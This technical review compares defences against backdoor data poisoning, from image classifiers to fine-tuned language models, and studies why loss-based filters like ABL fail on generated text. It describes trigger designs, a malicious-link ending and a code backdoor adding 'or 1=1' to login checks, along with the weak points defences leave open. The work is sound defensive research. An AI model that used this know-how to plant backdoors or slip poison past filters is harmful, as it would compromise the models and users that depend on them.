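Some attacks get through by weakening the link between trigger and label. Most of the defences need a model to learn the backdoor quickly and confidently. Adaptive-Blend prevents this because its trigger alone doesn't determine the label. HARVEY and V&B are especially exposed because they use a backdoored model as their detector. Adaptive-Blend was the hardest of the eight attacks for ABCS on both CIFAR-10 and traffic signs.

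WaNet spreads its trigger through the image as a slight distortion of the ordinary content, which is harder for a network to learn separately than a patch in the corner. Zhao and Wressnegger report that models learn stealthier backdoors of this kind more slowly, which undermines ranking samples by loss after 20 epochs.

DBD instead assumes that learning without labels will place a ship image containing the trigger near other ship images. The defence worked against WaNet on CIFAR-10, but low-frequency triggers still had an ASR of 97%. A smooth pattern across the whole image may survive the alterations applied to each image during this learning. The network could then learn the pattern as a separate feature and connect it to the target class in the final layer.

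Being spread out doesn't guarantee success, though. ABL stopped SSBA, whose faint pattern also covers the image, on two of the three datasets.

Clean-label attacks leave labels unchanged, so DBD has no labelling errors to find. Even so, the clean-label attack CLB was one of the least successful in the 2026 comparison, and its success rate averaged no more than 15% after any defence. DBD kept it to 3.9% on CIFAR-10, presumably because DBD learns from the images without labels rather than because it sorts them well.

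Other clean-label attacks are harder to stop. On CIFAR-100, Abad and colleagues tested Narcissus, which optimises its trigger and does not change the labels. Trap and Replace, which steers the backdoor into a part of the network that the defender then replaces, gave the most usable result, with an ASR of about 22% and a clean accuracy of about 53%. AIBD and Metasift lowered the ASR further, but their accuracy fell to single digits.

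An all-to-all attack has several target classes. The trigger shifts each class to another one, such as the next in the list. The model must recognise the original class as well as the trigger, so it no longer learns the backdoor much faster than the ordinary task. A defence that looks for one suspicious class also wrongly assumes that the attack has a single target.

The evidence on all-to-all attacks is limited because Zhao and Wressnegger tested only ABCS against them. With a Blend trigger on CIFAR-10, ABCS reduced the ASR to 1.9%, with a clean accuracy of 94.0%. Their combined score for accuracy and ASR implies that the attack's ASR was just under 90% without a defence, somewhat lower than for the usual single-target version. ABCS may work here because its entropy score does not use the label.

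### Several backdoors at once

Anyone can add material to a dataset collected from the web, so it may contain poison from several unrelated attackers. In *Protecting Against Simultaneous Data Poisoning Attacks*, Alex, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) planted up to seven backdoors in the same training set, with at most one trigger per image. On CIFAR-10, about 8% of the images were poisoned.

The backdoors coexisted easily, lowering clean accuracy by less than one percentage point, and some made others more effective. On traffic signs, a single-pixel trigger had an ASR of 1% alone but 93% alongside the others.

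The table gives the average ASR over all the attacks, first with each attack alone in the data and then with all of them together.

| Defence | CIFAR-10, one attack | CIFAR-10, all together | GTSRB, one attack | GTSRB, all together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.2% | 81.1% | 74.4% | 89.2% |
| Neural Cleanse | 55.6% | 81.1% | 9.7% | 89.2% |
| Spectral signatures | 21.7% | 46.4% | 50.9% | 80.8% |
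| ABL, filtering only | 81.3% | 63.9% | 45.5% | 86.2% |
| CBD | 9.7% | 15.1% | 12.2% | 9.7% |
| BaDLoss | 4.0% | 8.0% | 32.7% | 10.3% |

The effect is clearest with Neural Cleanse, which reconstructs the smallest trigger that would send images to each class and flags any class whose trigger is much smaller than the median. Alex and colleagues explain that when many classes are under attack, small triggers become normal and none stands out. That makes sense for CIFAR-10, which has only ten classes, but is less convincing for the traffic signs, where six attacks could affect at most six of the 43 classes and would hardly move the median.

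The results for ABL need more caution. Alex and colleagues found its gradient ascent unstable, so they instead discarded the 15% of samples with the lowest loss and retrained from scratch. On CIFAR-10, this version didn't help even against single attacks, so simultaneous attacks can't be the only cause of its failure.

They suggest that one fast-learned attack may fill ABL's whole set of suspect images, leaving the other attacks unnoticed. This could well happen when ABL isolates its usual 500 images. But their version isolated 7,500 images when only about 4,000 were poisoned, so the surviving poison must have had too high a loss to be among them. CBD kept the ASR low but wasn't usable, because its clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was about 71%, compared with 92% for ordinary training.

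### BaDLoss compares whole loss histories

Alex and colleagues found that models trained on CIFAR-10 learned some kinds of poison faster than clean images and others more slowly. The Narcissus samples had a higher loss than clean ones until about epoch 10 and a lower loss afterwards. A defence that flags only low-loss samples, or only high-loss ones, will miss some of these attacks.

Their defence, BaDLoss, instead looks for samples whose loss follows an unusual path. It needs 250 images known to be clean, which it mixes into the training data. It then trains a model for 30% of the planned epochs and records every sample's loss after each one. The list of losses for sample *i* is its trajectory $s_i$. BaDLoss finds the 50 clean trajectories closest to it and computes the score

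$$a_i = \frac{1}{50}\sum_{g\in \mathrm{NN}(s_i)}\ln\left(\lVert s_i-g\rVert_2+\epsilon\right)$$

where $\mathrm{NN}(s_i)$ contains those 50 trajectories, $\lVert s_i-g\rVert_2$ is the ordinary straight-line distance between two lists of losses, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents the logarithm of zero. BaDLoss discards the 40% of samples with the highest scores and trains a new model on the rest.

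To see why this catches both fast and slow poison, suppose a typical trusted image has losses of 2.0, 1.2 and 0.6 over three epochs.

| Sample | Losses | Distance from the trusted image |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary clean image | 1.8, 1.0, 0.5 | 0.30 |
| Poison learned quickly | 0.8, 0.1, 0.01 | 1.73 |
| Poison learned slowly | 2.6, 2.4, 2.0 | 1.94 |

ABL would rank the last sample as the least suspicious of the three, whereas BaDLoss ranks it as the most suspicious.

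With all seven attacks present on CIFAR-10, BaDLoss reduced the average attack success rate (ASR) from 81.1% to 8.0%, while clean accuracy fell from 91.8% to 88.4%. Two other tables in the same paper list the average ASR with BaDLoss as 11.4% for what appears to be the same setting, mainly because they list 29.7% instead of 6.2% for one attack. On ImageNet-1K, with 0.28% of the images poisoned, the average ASR fell from 88.6% to 15.6% and accuracy fell by 3.5 points.

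SIG, a clean-label attack with a striped trigger, got through most often. Its ASR after BaDLoss was 34% on CIFAR-10, 46% on ImageNet-1K and 53% on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. This may be because a striped image with its correct label has much the same loss history as any other image of its class.

Discarding 40% of CIFAR-10 removes 20,000 images, at least 16,000 of them clean. Rare classes lose the largest share of their clean images because their training losses are more erratic. On traffic signs, BaDLoss rejected 52.5% of the clean images in the smallest tenth of classes, compared with 25.5% in the largest tenth.

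Alex and colleagues chose to discard 40% by measuring the ASR on CIFAR-10 with triggers they knew, then used the same percentage on the other datasets. Discarding 30% would have left an average ASR of 33% on CIFAR-10. A real defender couldn't make that measurement and would have to trust that 40% is enough.

BaDLoss can also fail if the poisoned samples happen to have the same loss history as clean ones. The poisoning rate alone can change that history. One of the Blend-type attacks on CIFAR-10 was harder to learn than clean images at low rates and easier at high ones. Alex and colleagues think deliberately imitating clean loss histories would take too many training runs to be practical, but they didn't test an adaptive attack.

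## What breaks when the model generates text instead of choosing a class?

ABL's isolation stage needs only a loss for each training sample, so a developer could run it on a language model with few code changes. But its settings and assumptions come from classifiers, where the loss measures how well the model has learned a single label. The loss on a generated response combines dozens or hundreds of predictions, and the attacker may care about only a few of them.

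### One loss for a whole response

Take a training sample with a prompt $x$ and a response of $T$ tokens, $y_1$ to $y_T$. The usual fine-tuning loss for the response is the average over its tokens:

$$\ell_{\mathrm{seq}}(x,y) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_\theta(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})$$

where $y_{<t}$ stands for the correct tokens before $y_t$. With $T = 1$, this is the cross-entropy loss of a classifier.

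The harmful text may fill the whole response or only part of it. Wu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Gracefully Filtering Backdoor Samples for Generative Large Language Models without Retraining*, consider both cases and call a normal answer followed by malicious content the stealthier one. The harmful part can also be in the middle. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Code Language Models against Backdoor Attacks with Deceptive Cross-Entropy Loss*, planted a backdoor triggered by the token "bb" in a function's description. It made models write a working login function with "or 1=1" added to the password check, which lets anyone in. With 5% of the data poisoned, one model, CodeT5, had an ASR of 97%. Its BLEU score, which measures overlap with the reference code, fell only from 75.3 to 74.7 on ordinary prompts.

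Suppose a poisoned response has 20 ordinary tokens with an average loss of 1.0 and 10 malicious tokens with an average loss of 0.02. The loss on the response is

$$\frac{20\times 1.0 + 10\times 0.02}{30} \approx 0.67$$

An easy clean answer might have a loss of 0.3, lower than that of a poisoned answer that also contains ordinary text. ABL would then isolate the clean answer first, even though the model has learned the malicious text almost perfectly. A longer ordinary part makes the poison harder to detect.

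| Ordinary tokens (loss 1.0) | Malicious tokens (loss 0.02) | Loss on the response |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0.02 |
| 20 | 10 | 0.67 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.91 |
| 500 | 10 | 0.98 |

In the last row, the malicious text lowers the loss by only 0.02, far less than the likely difference between an easy question and a hard one. These numbers are invented, and the argument follows from the formula, not from an experiment.

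Summing the token losses instead of averaging them wouldn't help, because short answers would then tend to rank lowest whatever they contained. A defender could rank responses by their most predictable stretch of ten tokens. That would catch the poisoned response in the example, but clean text also has very predictable stretches, such as stock phrases, long names and repeated lines of code.

A low loss on the malicious tokens is also weak evidence that the model has learned the backdoor. If the malicious text is a fixed sentence, the model can predict most of it from its opening words, as with any sentence it has seen many times, so only the first token or two need to depend on the trigger. Clarke and colleagues conclude more broadly, from their experiments with diluted poison, that nobody can reliably infer from individual training examples what a model will learn. This is a problem for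 any defence that scores samples one at a time.

### What would a threshold of 0.5 mean?

For a classifier, ABL's loss threshold γ of 0.5 corresponds to a probability of about 61% for the label. For a generated response, it corresponds to a geometric mean probability of about 61% per token, so a five-token answer at the threshold has an overall probability of about 8%, and a 30-token answer has a probability of about three in ten million.

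Responses also differ in how low their loss should go. A pretrained model may already assign high probability to the answer to a simple factual question, so the loss could be below 0.5 before fine-tuning begins. A request for a short story has many good answers, and a well-trained model should spread its probability among them, so its loss on any particular story may never get near 0.5. With a single γ, local gradient ascent would push up the loss on the factual answer from the start but never do so for the story.

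In the worked example, gradient ascent would act on the wrong sample. The clean answer has a loss of 0.3, below the threshold, so training would raise its loss. The poisoned response has a loss of 0.67, above the threshold, so training would keep lowering its loss, including on the malicious ending. Gradient ascent on the poisoned response would begin only when the average loss on its ordinary tokens fell to 0.74.

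Unlearning would have a similar problem. The slope of a token's loss with respect to its logit has size 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gives that token. This is about 0.63 for an ordinary token with a loss of 1.0 and 0.02 for a malicious token with a loss of 0.02. Gradient ascent on the whole response would therefore initially push about 32 times as hard on each ordinary token as on each malicious one.

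### A fixed malicious response is easier to find

Low-loss isolation could still work against some attacks on generators. *A Patch-based Cross-view Regularized Framework for Backdoor Defense* (Fang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies models that answer questions about images. In its threat model, the attacker adds a trigger to some of the images and pairs them all with one predefined harmful response. Because the response is always the same and contains no ordinary tokens that would raise the average loss, its loss could fall almost to zero while the model is still learning to give varied answers to clean prompts. This case, the first row of the table, closely resembles a classifier with one target class.

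Fang and colleagues base their own defence on a related pattern. They alter a random patch of each image and expect the wording of a normal response to vary a little, while a backdoored response stays almost identical.

Even if the backdoor's response is fixed, ABL could isolate the wrong samples. Many instruction datasets repeat a clean reply many times, such as a standard refusal, and the model would learn that quickly too. If such replies made up more than 1% of the data, they could fill the whole suspect set. Fang and colleagues also point out that when few samples are poisoned, a training batch may contain one poisoned sample or none, so the signal in the gradients is sparse.

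### There may be no shared target

ABL can unlearn a classifier's backdoor with only 1% of the data, partly because the poisoned samples share a single target class. If every poisoned response from a generative model ends with the same sentence, the suspect samples share those tokens, and the effects of gradient ascent could still add up. But an attacker may want a different wrong answer to each question, or insecure code that fits each program. The poisoned responses might then have few tokens in common, and unlearning some of them might do little to unlearn the rest.

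The lack of classes causes more trouble for other defences. Activation clustering and spectral signatures look for an odd group within each class, so they need some other way to divide the data. Wu, Cheng and colleagues think that defences based on a classifier's output scores are impractical for generators because the output is much larger. A sentiment classifier returns two scores per review. Llama-2, a family of language models from Meta, has a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens and returns a score for each one at every position, so a 30-token response comes with nearly a million scores. ABL avoids this difficulty by reducing them all to one loss, but that loss doesn't distinguish the malicious part of the response from the rest.

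### Fine-tuning may end before isolation begins

ABL isolates suspect samples after 20 epochs. *BackdoorVLM* (2025), a benchmark of attacks on models that take both images and text, fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5 for only two. *Robust Anti-Backdoor Instruction Tuning in LVLMs* (2025) used three epochs for its standard, undefended training. Two or three epochs give a defender little chance to see the losses of poisoned and clean samples separate.

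The number of epochs can be misleading, though, because one pass through a large dataset takes many updates. The dataset in *Robust Anti-Backdoor Instruction Tuning in LVLMs* has 2.8 million samples, and at that study's batch size of 16, one pass over all of them would take 175,000 updates. A gap in the loss could appear and disappear within the first epoch. To use it, the defender would have to know when to pause training, and then compute the loss on every sample with the same version of the model, since losses recorded at different points in the epoch aren't comparable.

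### How did ABL do on a pretrained language model?

ABL seems not to have been tested directly on text generators. Neither Wu, Cheng and colleagues nor *GradSentry* (2026) includes it when comparing defences on the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama-2. In their 2025 survey, Zhou and colleagues found that many defences had been validated only on simpler text classification tasks, not on text generation.

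The closest test used classifiers built on a pretrained language model. In *Setting the Trap*, Tang, Yuan and colleagues (2023) adapted ABL to RoBERTa, which they fine-tuned to classify film reviews as positive or negative. The triggers were meaningless words or an irrelevant sentence. They isolated 1% of the training data, trying three values of γ and three lengths for the isolation stage. The table gives the share of isolated samples that were poisoned.

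| Length of isolation stage | γ = 0.5 | γ = 1.0 | γ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One epoch | 2.1% | 5.1% | 5.5% |
| Five epochs | 11.7% | 12.3% | 12.4% |
| Ten epochs | 13.5% | 15.3% | 15.6% |

At least 84% of the suspects were clean in every setting. Several other experiments in the paper poisoned 5% of the data, and if this one did too, picking suspects at random would have worked better than isolating them after one epoch with γ at 0.5. Isolation improved with more epochs, which suggests that short fine-tuning does hurt ABL, but the gain from five epochs to ten was small. After unlearning, the ASR was still between 67% and 91% across two sizes of RoBERTa, two datasets and two attacks.

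Each review in this test had one label and one loss, so averaging over tokens can't explain the failure. Tang and colleagues attribute it to pretraining. Before fine-tuning, RoBERTa already represents the meaning of sentences well, so it needs little further training to classify reviews and learns that task before the backdoor. An image classifier trained from scratch starts without useful representations.

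Tang and colleagues found the usual order again, with poisoned samples learned before clean ones, in the lower layers of RoBERTa. They froze the model and trained a small classifier on the output of one layer at a time. On the lower layers, which mostly capture words and phrases, the classifier fitted the poisoned samples within about 300 updates while its loss on clean samples stayed high. Those layers contain enough information to detect a trigger but not enough to judge a review. Their defence therefore attaches a small classifier to a low layer and gives less weight to samples that this classifier learns easily. It brought the ASR below 8% in the same eight comparisons. Tang and colleagues both designed this defence and adapted ABL, so the comparison could favour their method, but they searched over γ and the number of epochs, which makes bad settings a less likely explanation for ABL's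 results.

Models that generate code may also learn the task first. Yang and colleagues report that several such models concentrate on the main features of the data early in training and become sensitive to triggers later. But Wu, Cheng and colleagues cite earlier work in which language models learned the backdoor faster than the ordinary task. That work measured learning in the "frequency space" of the model's input–output mapping, where a rule that gives the same output for many different inputs counts as low-frequency. The two findings may be compatible, because they used different measurements and models. Still, a defender can't assume that the samples with the lowest loss after one epoch of fine-tuning are the poisoned ones.

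### Four defences on Llama-2

Wu, Cheng and colleagues ran a pilot experiment that tested other defences, but not ABL, on a model that generates text. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on FreebaseQA, a set of factual questions, with 10% of the samples poisoned. Each poisoned sample kept its correct answer, followed by an instruction to click a malicious link. Mixed responses like these should be hard for ABL.

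They used three kinds of trigger. The BadNets version inserted rare words such as "cf". AddSent inserted the sentence "I watch this 3D movie". CBA put "consider" in the instruction and "done" in the question. The defences work in quite different ways:

- CUBE fine-tunes the model on the poisoned data, takes the internal representation of each sample from the last hidden layer and clusters them. It removes the samples that it identifies as poisoned, and the defender fine-tunes again on the rest.
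- MuScleLoRA freezes the model and trains small added modules, called low-rank adapters. It rescales them so that the detailed, high-frequency clean task becomes easier to learn relative to the backdoor. It also steers each update towards the direction suggested by some trusted clean data.
- DeCE, from Yang and colleagues, keeps all the samples and changes the loss. Because cross-entropy has no upper limit, a poisoned label that the model finds surprising can pull hard on the parameters. DeCE smooths the labels and gradually gives more weight to the model's own predictions, which puts a limit on that pull.
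- CleanGen acts after training. While the model is writing, it replaces suspicious tokens with those of another model that the defender trusts.

| Defence | BadNets: accuracy / ASR | AddSent: accuracy / ASR | CBA: accuracy / ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.5% / 99.3% | 63.1% / 98.5% | 62.4% / 95.4% |
| CUBE | 60.5% / 0% | 59.6% / 0% | 59.0% / 0% |
| MuScleLoRA | 39.9% / 0% | 39.0% / 0% | 39.1% / 0.05% |
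| DeCE | 60.3% / 95.2% | 60.5% / 21.6% | 61.2% / 95.6% |
| CleanGen | 29.1% / 0% | 33.7% / 0% | 33.3% / 0% |

CUBE removed all three backdoors and lost 3.0 to 3.6 points of clean accuracy. MuScleLoRA was just as effective against the backdoors but lost more than 23 points each time. Wu, Cheng and colleagues attribute this loss to constraints that are too strict for free-form answers. CleanGen lost even more accuracy. DeCE preserved accuracy but did almost nothing against BadNets and CBA.

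Moving from classes to text therefore hinders some defences much more than others. CUBE doesn't depend on an average loss, and the representations it uses can reveal a trigger in the prompt even when most of the response is ordinary. DeCE may have failed because the ending is fixed. Once the model has seen "and click" followed by the same link many times, it gives those tokens a high probability, so a limit on the loss for low-probability tokens doesn't affect them. This is a guess, since the paper says only that regularising the loss wasn't enough.

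CUBE's success also has limits. Wu, Cheng and colleagues found that clean and poisoned samples each split into two clusters some distance apart, which makes it hard to tell which to remove and may explain the lost accuracy. The defender also has to fine-tune the model twice. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) reports that CUBE has had mixed results elsewhere and has little effect on clean-label poison. The pilot didn't include a clean-label attack, and it poisoned 10% of the data, which gives a clustering method many poisoned samples to find.

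Wu, Cheng and colleagues count an output only if it matches the expected text exactly, and they describe their figures as lower bounds. So an ASR of 0% doesn't rule out a model that still adds a slightly different version of the malicious sentence. They use the pilot to motivate their own filter, GraCeFul, which clusters samples by their gradients instead.

### Forecasts

A forecasting model returns a series of numbers, so it too has no classes. In 2026, *TimeGuard* adapted 13 existing defences, including ABL, to such models. In one dataset, PEMS03, each sample covers many traffic measurements, called channels, over 12 time steps, and the model predicts the next 12. The attacker poisoned 3% of the time points and 30% of the channels, so that a pattern in the recent data would make the model forecast a shape the attacker had chosen.

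*TimeGuard* measures two average errors. A defence should keep the error on clean data low and increase the error on triggered data, which is the distance between the forecast and the attacker's chosen shape. A combined score runs from 0 to 1, where 0.5 means no net benefit. The table gives averages over three forecasting models, first for a fixed random trigger and then for BackTime, an attack that generates a trigger for each sample.

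| Defence | Fixed trigger: clean error | Distance from attacker's shape | Score | BackTime: clean error | Distance from attacker's shape | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.6 | 17.8 | – | 17.6 | 14.2 | – |
| ABL | 19.6 | 19.1 | 0.493 | 18.8 | 14.5 | 0.509 |
| PDB | 18.6 | 54.7 | 0.693 | 19.0 | 22.4 | 0.639 |
| TimeGuard | 17.9 | 104.7 | 0.868 | 18.0 | 39.3 | 0.808 |
| TimeGuard, whole samples | 18.3 | 16.1 | 0.478 | 19.1 | 14.9 | 0.507 |

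ABL made forecasts on clean inputs worse and barely changed those on triggered inputs. When *TimeGuard* plotted the training losses for one of the models, the loss on poisoned samples converged with the loss on clean samples within the first few epochs, so ABL could barely use loss to separate them. PDB did better, but it needs trusted clean data.

The last row is the most relevant to text. TimeGuard normally judges each channel separately when deciding which stretches of data to trust. When the researchers made it judge whole samples instead, the benefit disappeared. Most channels in a poisoned sample are clean, and they outweigh the few that aren't, much as 20 ordinary tokens outweigh 10 malicious ones. This experiment supports the argument about averages, although it didn't involve language.

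*TimeGuard* also gives two reasons that don't apply to language models. One is the use of a continuous error instead of a choice between discrete options, but language models still choose among discrete tokens. The other is that samples overlap, since a window of 12 time steps shares most of its data with the next window, but separate prompts don't overlap in this way.

### Estimating someone's age

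The training loss can still reveal poison in a task without classes, given enough time. In *Try to Poison My Deep Learning Data?*, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2025) trained a model to estimate people's ages from photographs. They put a white square on 1% of the 4,113 training images and changed their age labels to 50. Without a defence, the backdoor worked every time. Their method, Telltale, found all the poisoned images and wrongly flagged 0.04% of the clean ones, or about two photographs.

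Telltale records the loss on every sample after each epoch but discards the early epochs, which ABL relies on, and keeps only those after the model has stopped improving much. In these later epochs, clean and poisoned samples differ more in how their losses fluctuate. A small network compresses each loss history, and a Fourier transform converts it into frequencies. A clustering algorithm then looks for outliers and, unlike the one in activation clustering, doesn't have to return two groups.

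Gao, Peng and colleagues discarded the early epochs partly because poisoned samples don't always have a low loss in them. On CIFAR-10, they tested a backdoor that worked only on images of aeroplanes, and its poisoned samples often had a higher loss than clean ones. With Narcissus, the optimised clean-label attack, poisoned samples had a higher loss than clean ones throughout 400 epochs.

The age test favours Telltale, however. Every poisoned face got the same label, which is comparable to a text generator giving a fixed malicious response rather than a normal answer with a harmful ending. Telltale also needs a long training run. The age model trained for 80 epochs, and the method used roughly the last 34. Its two tests on text were both classification tasks, with models trained for 50 and 100 epochs. A language model fine-tuned for two or three epochs would leave almost no loss history to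 analyse.

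## Can poisoned samples be filtered out before a language model is fine-tuned?

The loss on a response is a single number, and the malicious part of the response may barely change it. The gradient of that loss is far more detailed, because it has one number for every parameter and shows how training on the sample would change the model. Two recent filters compute this gradient for each sample before fine-tuning and remove samples whose gradients look suspicious. A third filter compares the text of the responses instead.

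### What does a gradient record about a response?

Any model trained by gradient descent has a gradient for every sample, whether the model classifies images or writes text. For a given model, these gradients all have the same shape, so a defender can use them to compare responses of different lengths, and the samples don't need classes.

Both gradient filters use the output layer, a matrix $W$ that turns the model's internal state at each position into a score for every token in the vocabulary. For a response of $T$ tokens, the gradient of the average loss is

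$$\nabla_W\,\ell = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(p_t - e_{y_t})\,h_t^{\top}$$

where $h_t$ is the internal state at position $t$, $p_t$ lists the model's predicted probabilities, and $e_{y_t}$ has a 1 for the correct token and 0 elsewhere. Each token adds one term to the sum. The term is small if the model expected the token and large if it didn't.

Filtering before fine-tuning therefore helps the defender. The model still assigns a low probability to a malicious link at the end of an answer, so the link should contribute strongly to the gradient. ABL would look for the same link after the model had learned it, when its loss and gradient were both small.

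### GraCeFul, step by step

GraCeFul, the filter that Wu, Cheng and colleagues proposed after their pilot, works in six steps:

1. Compute the output layer's gradient for one sample at a time. For Llama-2-7B this is a matrix of 32,000 by 4,096 numbers, or about 131 million.
2. Apply a two-dimensional discrete cosine transform, which rewrites the matrix as a sum of wave patterns, from smooth (low-frequency) to rapidly changing (high-frequency). JPEG image compression uses the same transform.
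3. Keep the lowest eighth of the frequencies in each direction, which leaves about two million numbers.
4. Reduce these to 32 by principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the samples differ most.
5. Divide the samples into two clusters by hierarchical clustering, comparing the directions of their 32-number lists and ignoring their lengths.
6. Discard the smaller cluster and fine-tune on the larger one.

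It is unclear how much the cosine transform contributes. In a photograph, neighbouring pixels tend to be similar, so low frequencies capture its broad shapes. But neighbouring rows of the output layer belong to tokens that are merely adjacent in the vocabulary list, so a smooth pattern across them has no obvious meaning. Wu, Cheng and colleagues tried other layers and clustering algorithms, but didn't report a test without the transform.

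The filter's performance depends heavily on which layer the gradients come from. Gradients from an adapter in the last attention layer worked as well as those from the output layer. With an adapter in the first layer, the filter missed so many poisoned samples that the attack success rate stayed between 60% and 99%.

### Results on four question-answering datasets

Wu, Cheng and colleagues again used Llama-2-7B, a 10% poisoning rate, and the three triggers and malicious link from their pilot. They used 3,401 to 5,000 samples from each dataset. The table gives the range across the three triggers. Recall is the share of poisoned samples that the filter catches.

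| Dataset | Recall | ASR, no defence | ASR, GraCeFul | Clean accuracy, no defence | Clean accuracy, GraCeFul |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebQA | 87–89% | 82–99% | 0% | 46.4–47.6% | 44.5–46.1% |
| FreebaseQA | 100% | 95–99% | 0% | 62.4–63.5% | 63.2–64.3% |
| NQ | 98–100% | 96–98% | 0% | 72.1–74.3% | 73.3–75.0% |
| CoQA | 99.6–100% | 96–98% | 0% | 70.7–72.3% | 69.7–71.9% |

The filter flagged almost no clean samples. By contrast, CUBE, the best of the older defences in the pilot, caught all the poisoned samples but in one case also discarded roughly 2,950 of 4,500 clean ones.

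On WebQA, GraCeFul missed about 40 of the 340 poisoned samples, yet the backdoor never worked. Forty may be too few to implant a backdoor with this kind of fine-tuning, since Souly and colleagues needed 50 to 90 for a simple backdoor in another model. With the same recall, GraCeFul would miss more poisoned samples in a larger dataset.

On CoQA, filtering took 40 minutes and fine-tuning on the remaining data took 234 minutes. Fine-tuning without a defence took 252 minutes. Memory is a bigger constraint. Storing two million numbers for each of 5,000 samples takes about 20 gigabytes at two bytes per number, and a million samples would take about 4 terabytes.

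These datasets also make filtering easier. Their correct answers average only about five tokens, while the malicious ending has at least seven, so most of a poisoned response is identical across samples. A longer correct answer would dilute the ending's effect on the average gradient, as it does on the average loss.

### When the smaller cluster isn't the poison

Steps 5 and 6 assume that the dataset contains some poisoned samples but that most samples are clean. If more than half are poisoned, the filter discards the clean samples and keeps the poisoned ones. Wu, Cheng and colleagues tested poisoning rates from 5% to 35% and consider higher rates impractical for an attacker.

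Clean datasets are more common, and in them every sample in the smaller cluster is wrongly flagged as poisoned. *GradSentry*, a 2026 paper that shares two authors with GraCeFul, found that GraCeFul kept 96% of FreebaseQA when the data was unpoisoned, but only 78% of CoQA and 52% of WebQA. Activation clustering has the same weakness with images.

### GradSentry scores each sample separately

The filter in *GradSentry* avoids clustering by giving each sample a score based on its own gradient. It breaks the gradient matrix down by singular value decomposition, which writes a matrix as a sum of simple patterns. Each pattern has a singular value, a number that measures its strength. GradSentry takes the 16 largest, $\sigma_1$ to $\sigma_{16}$, and divides each by their total to get shares $p_1$ to $p_{16}$. The normalised spectral entropy is

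$$\bar{H} = -\frac{1}{\log k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} p_j\log p_j$$

with $k = 16$. It is 0 if one pattern accounts for the whole gradient and 1 if all 16 are equally strong. Two invented gradients with four singular values each show the difference:

| Singular values | Shares | Normalised entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 8, 1, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.80, 0.10, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.51 |
| 4, 3, 2, 1 | 0.40, 0.30, 0.20, 0.10 | 0.92 |

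GradSentry treats high entropy as a sign of poison. The reasoning is that a clean sample mostly reinforces patterns the model already has, while the model has to learn both the ordinary answer and the backdoor from a poisoned one, which spreads the sample's gradient over more directions. The method fits a smooth curve to the distribution of scores and sets the threshold at the lowest point between the two peaks. If there aren't two clear peaks, it uses 0.7.

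*GradSentry* tested this on the same four datasets with Llama-2-7B, adding a fourth attack that rewrites the whole input in the style of the Bible. With 10% of the samples poisoned, recall was 100% and the ASR was 0% in all 16 combinations of attack and dataset. On WebQA, again the hardest dataset, the filter discarded roughly 250 to 300 clean samples along with the 340 poisoned ones. Clean accuracy still stayed within two points of the undefended model's.

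GradSentry's advantage over clustering is largest at extreme poisoning rates. Its recall stayed at 100% as the poisoned share of the data rose from 1% to 90%. Its F1 score, which combines recall with precision, averaged 82% when at most 5% of the data was poisoned. When more than half was poisoned, it averaged 99%, while the clustering methods GraCeFul and CUBE fell to 50% or less. On clean data, GradSentry kept 89% of WebQA and over 99% of each of the other three datasets. It took 99 to 209 seconds per dataset, compared with 194 to 584 for GraCeFul, and it stores only one number per sample.

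The fallback threshold may not suit every model. The best cut-off was around 0.70 for Qwen2.5 and Mistral but often around 0.80 for Vicuna and Pythia. A clean dataset that triggered the fallback could lose many more samples with Vicuna or Pythia.

### Could GradSentry be measuring length?

The gradient formula suggests that response length is a simpler explanation for GradSentry's results. The gradient is a sum with one term per token, so a $T$-token response gives it at most $T$ nonzero singular values. If the loss covers only the response, a five-token answer can't score above log 5 / log 16, about 0.58, whatever it contains. A response needs at least seven tokens to score above 0.7.

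Correct answers in these datasets average about five tokens, and the malicious ending adds at least seven more. The filter may therefore be partly separating responses by length. If so, it would flag long clean answers and miss a backdoor that replaced one short answer with another. This limit wouldn't apply if the loss also covered the much longer prompt. A test with clean and poisoned responses of equal length would show whether the filter relies on length.

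*GradSentry* also tests an adaptive attack that adds ordinary sentences to the prompt, keeps half or 70% of the correct answer and then appends the usual malicious ending. Recall was still 100%, but the attack left the ending untouched and shortened the correct part, so it changed neither of the features most likely to reveal the poison. The paper limits its robustness claim to this attack and notes that a stronger attacker could choose poisoned text specifically to lower the entropy.

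### Looking for responses that resemble each other

Some filters don't use gradients. In *Detecting Stealthy Backdoor Samples based on Intra-class Distance for Large Language Models*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) present RFTC, a two-stage method based on the assumption that poisoned responses share a malicious phrase while clean responses differ widely.

RFTC filters the dataset in two stages. In the first, a small reference model responds to each prompt. RFTC then splits the dataset's response into sentences and checks how many of each sentence's two-word sequences also occur in the reference model's response. It marks the sample as suspicious if almost none of the sequences in any one sentence do. In the second stage, RFTC represents each suspicious response by its words, giving more weight to words that are rare in the other responses, and groups the responses with *k*-means. It treats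 the most scattered group as clean and discards the other groups.

Either stage alone flags many clean samples. In tests on 10,000 translation samples, the reference model alone flagged about 15% of the clean ones, and clustering alone flagged 23–44% of them when 1% of the data was poisoned. Across two Chinese–English translation datasets and CoQA, the full method caught 96–99.8% of the poison, flagged almost no clean samples and reduced the attack success rate to 0%. In one test with 1% poison, however, it caught 65%. On unpoisoned CoQA, it discarded 9.4% of the data.

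Chen, Zhang and colleagues also ran GraCeFul, and theirs is the only independent test of that filter covered here. The table shows its recall, then the ASR after fine-tuning.

| Trigger | IWSLT translation | WMT18 translation | CoQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare words | 49% / 79% | 84% / 62% | 100% / 0% |
| Pairs of interjections | 34% / 87% | 100% / 0% | 67% / 42% |
| Sentence structure | 98% / 0% | 99% / 0% | 100% / 0% |

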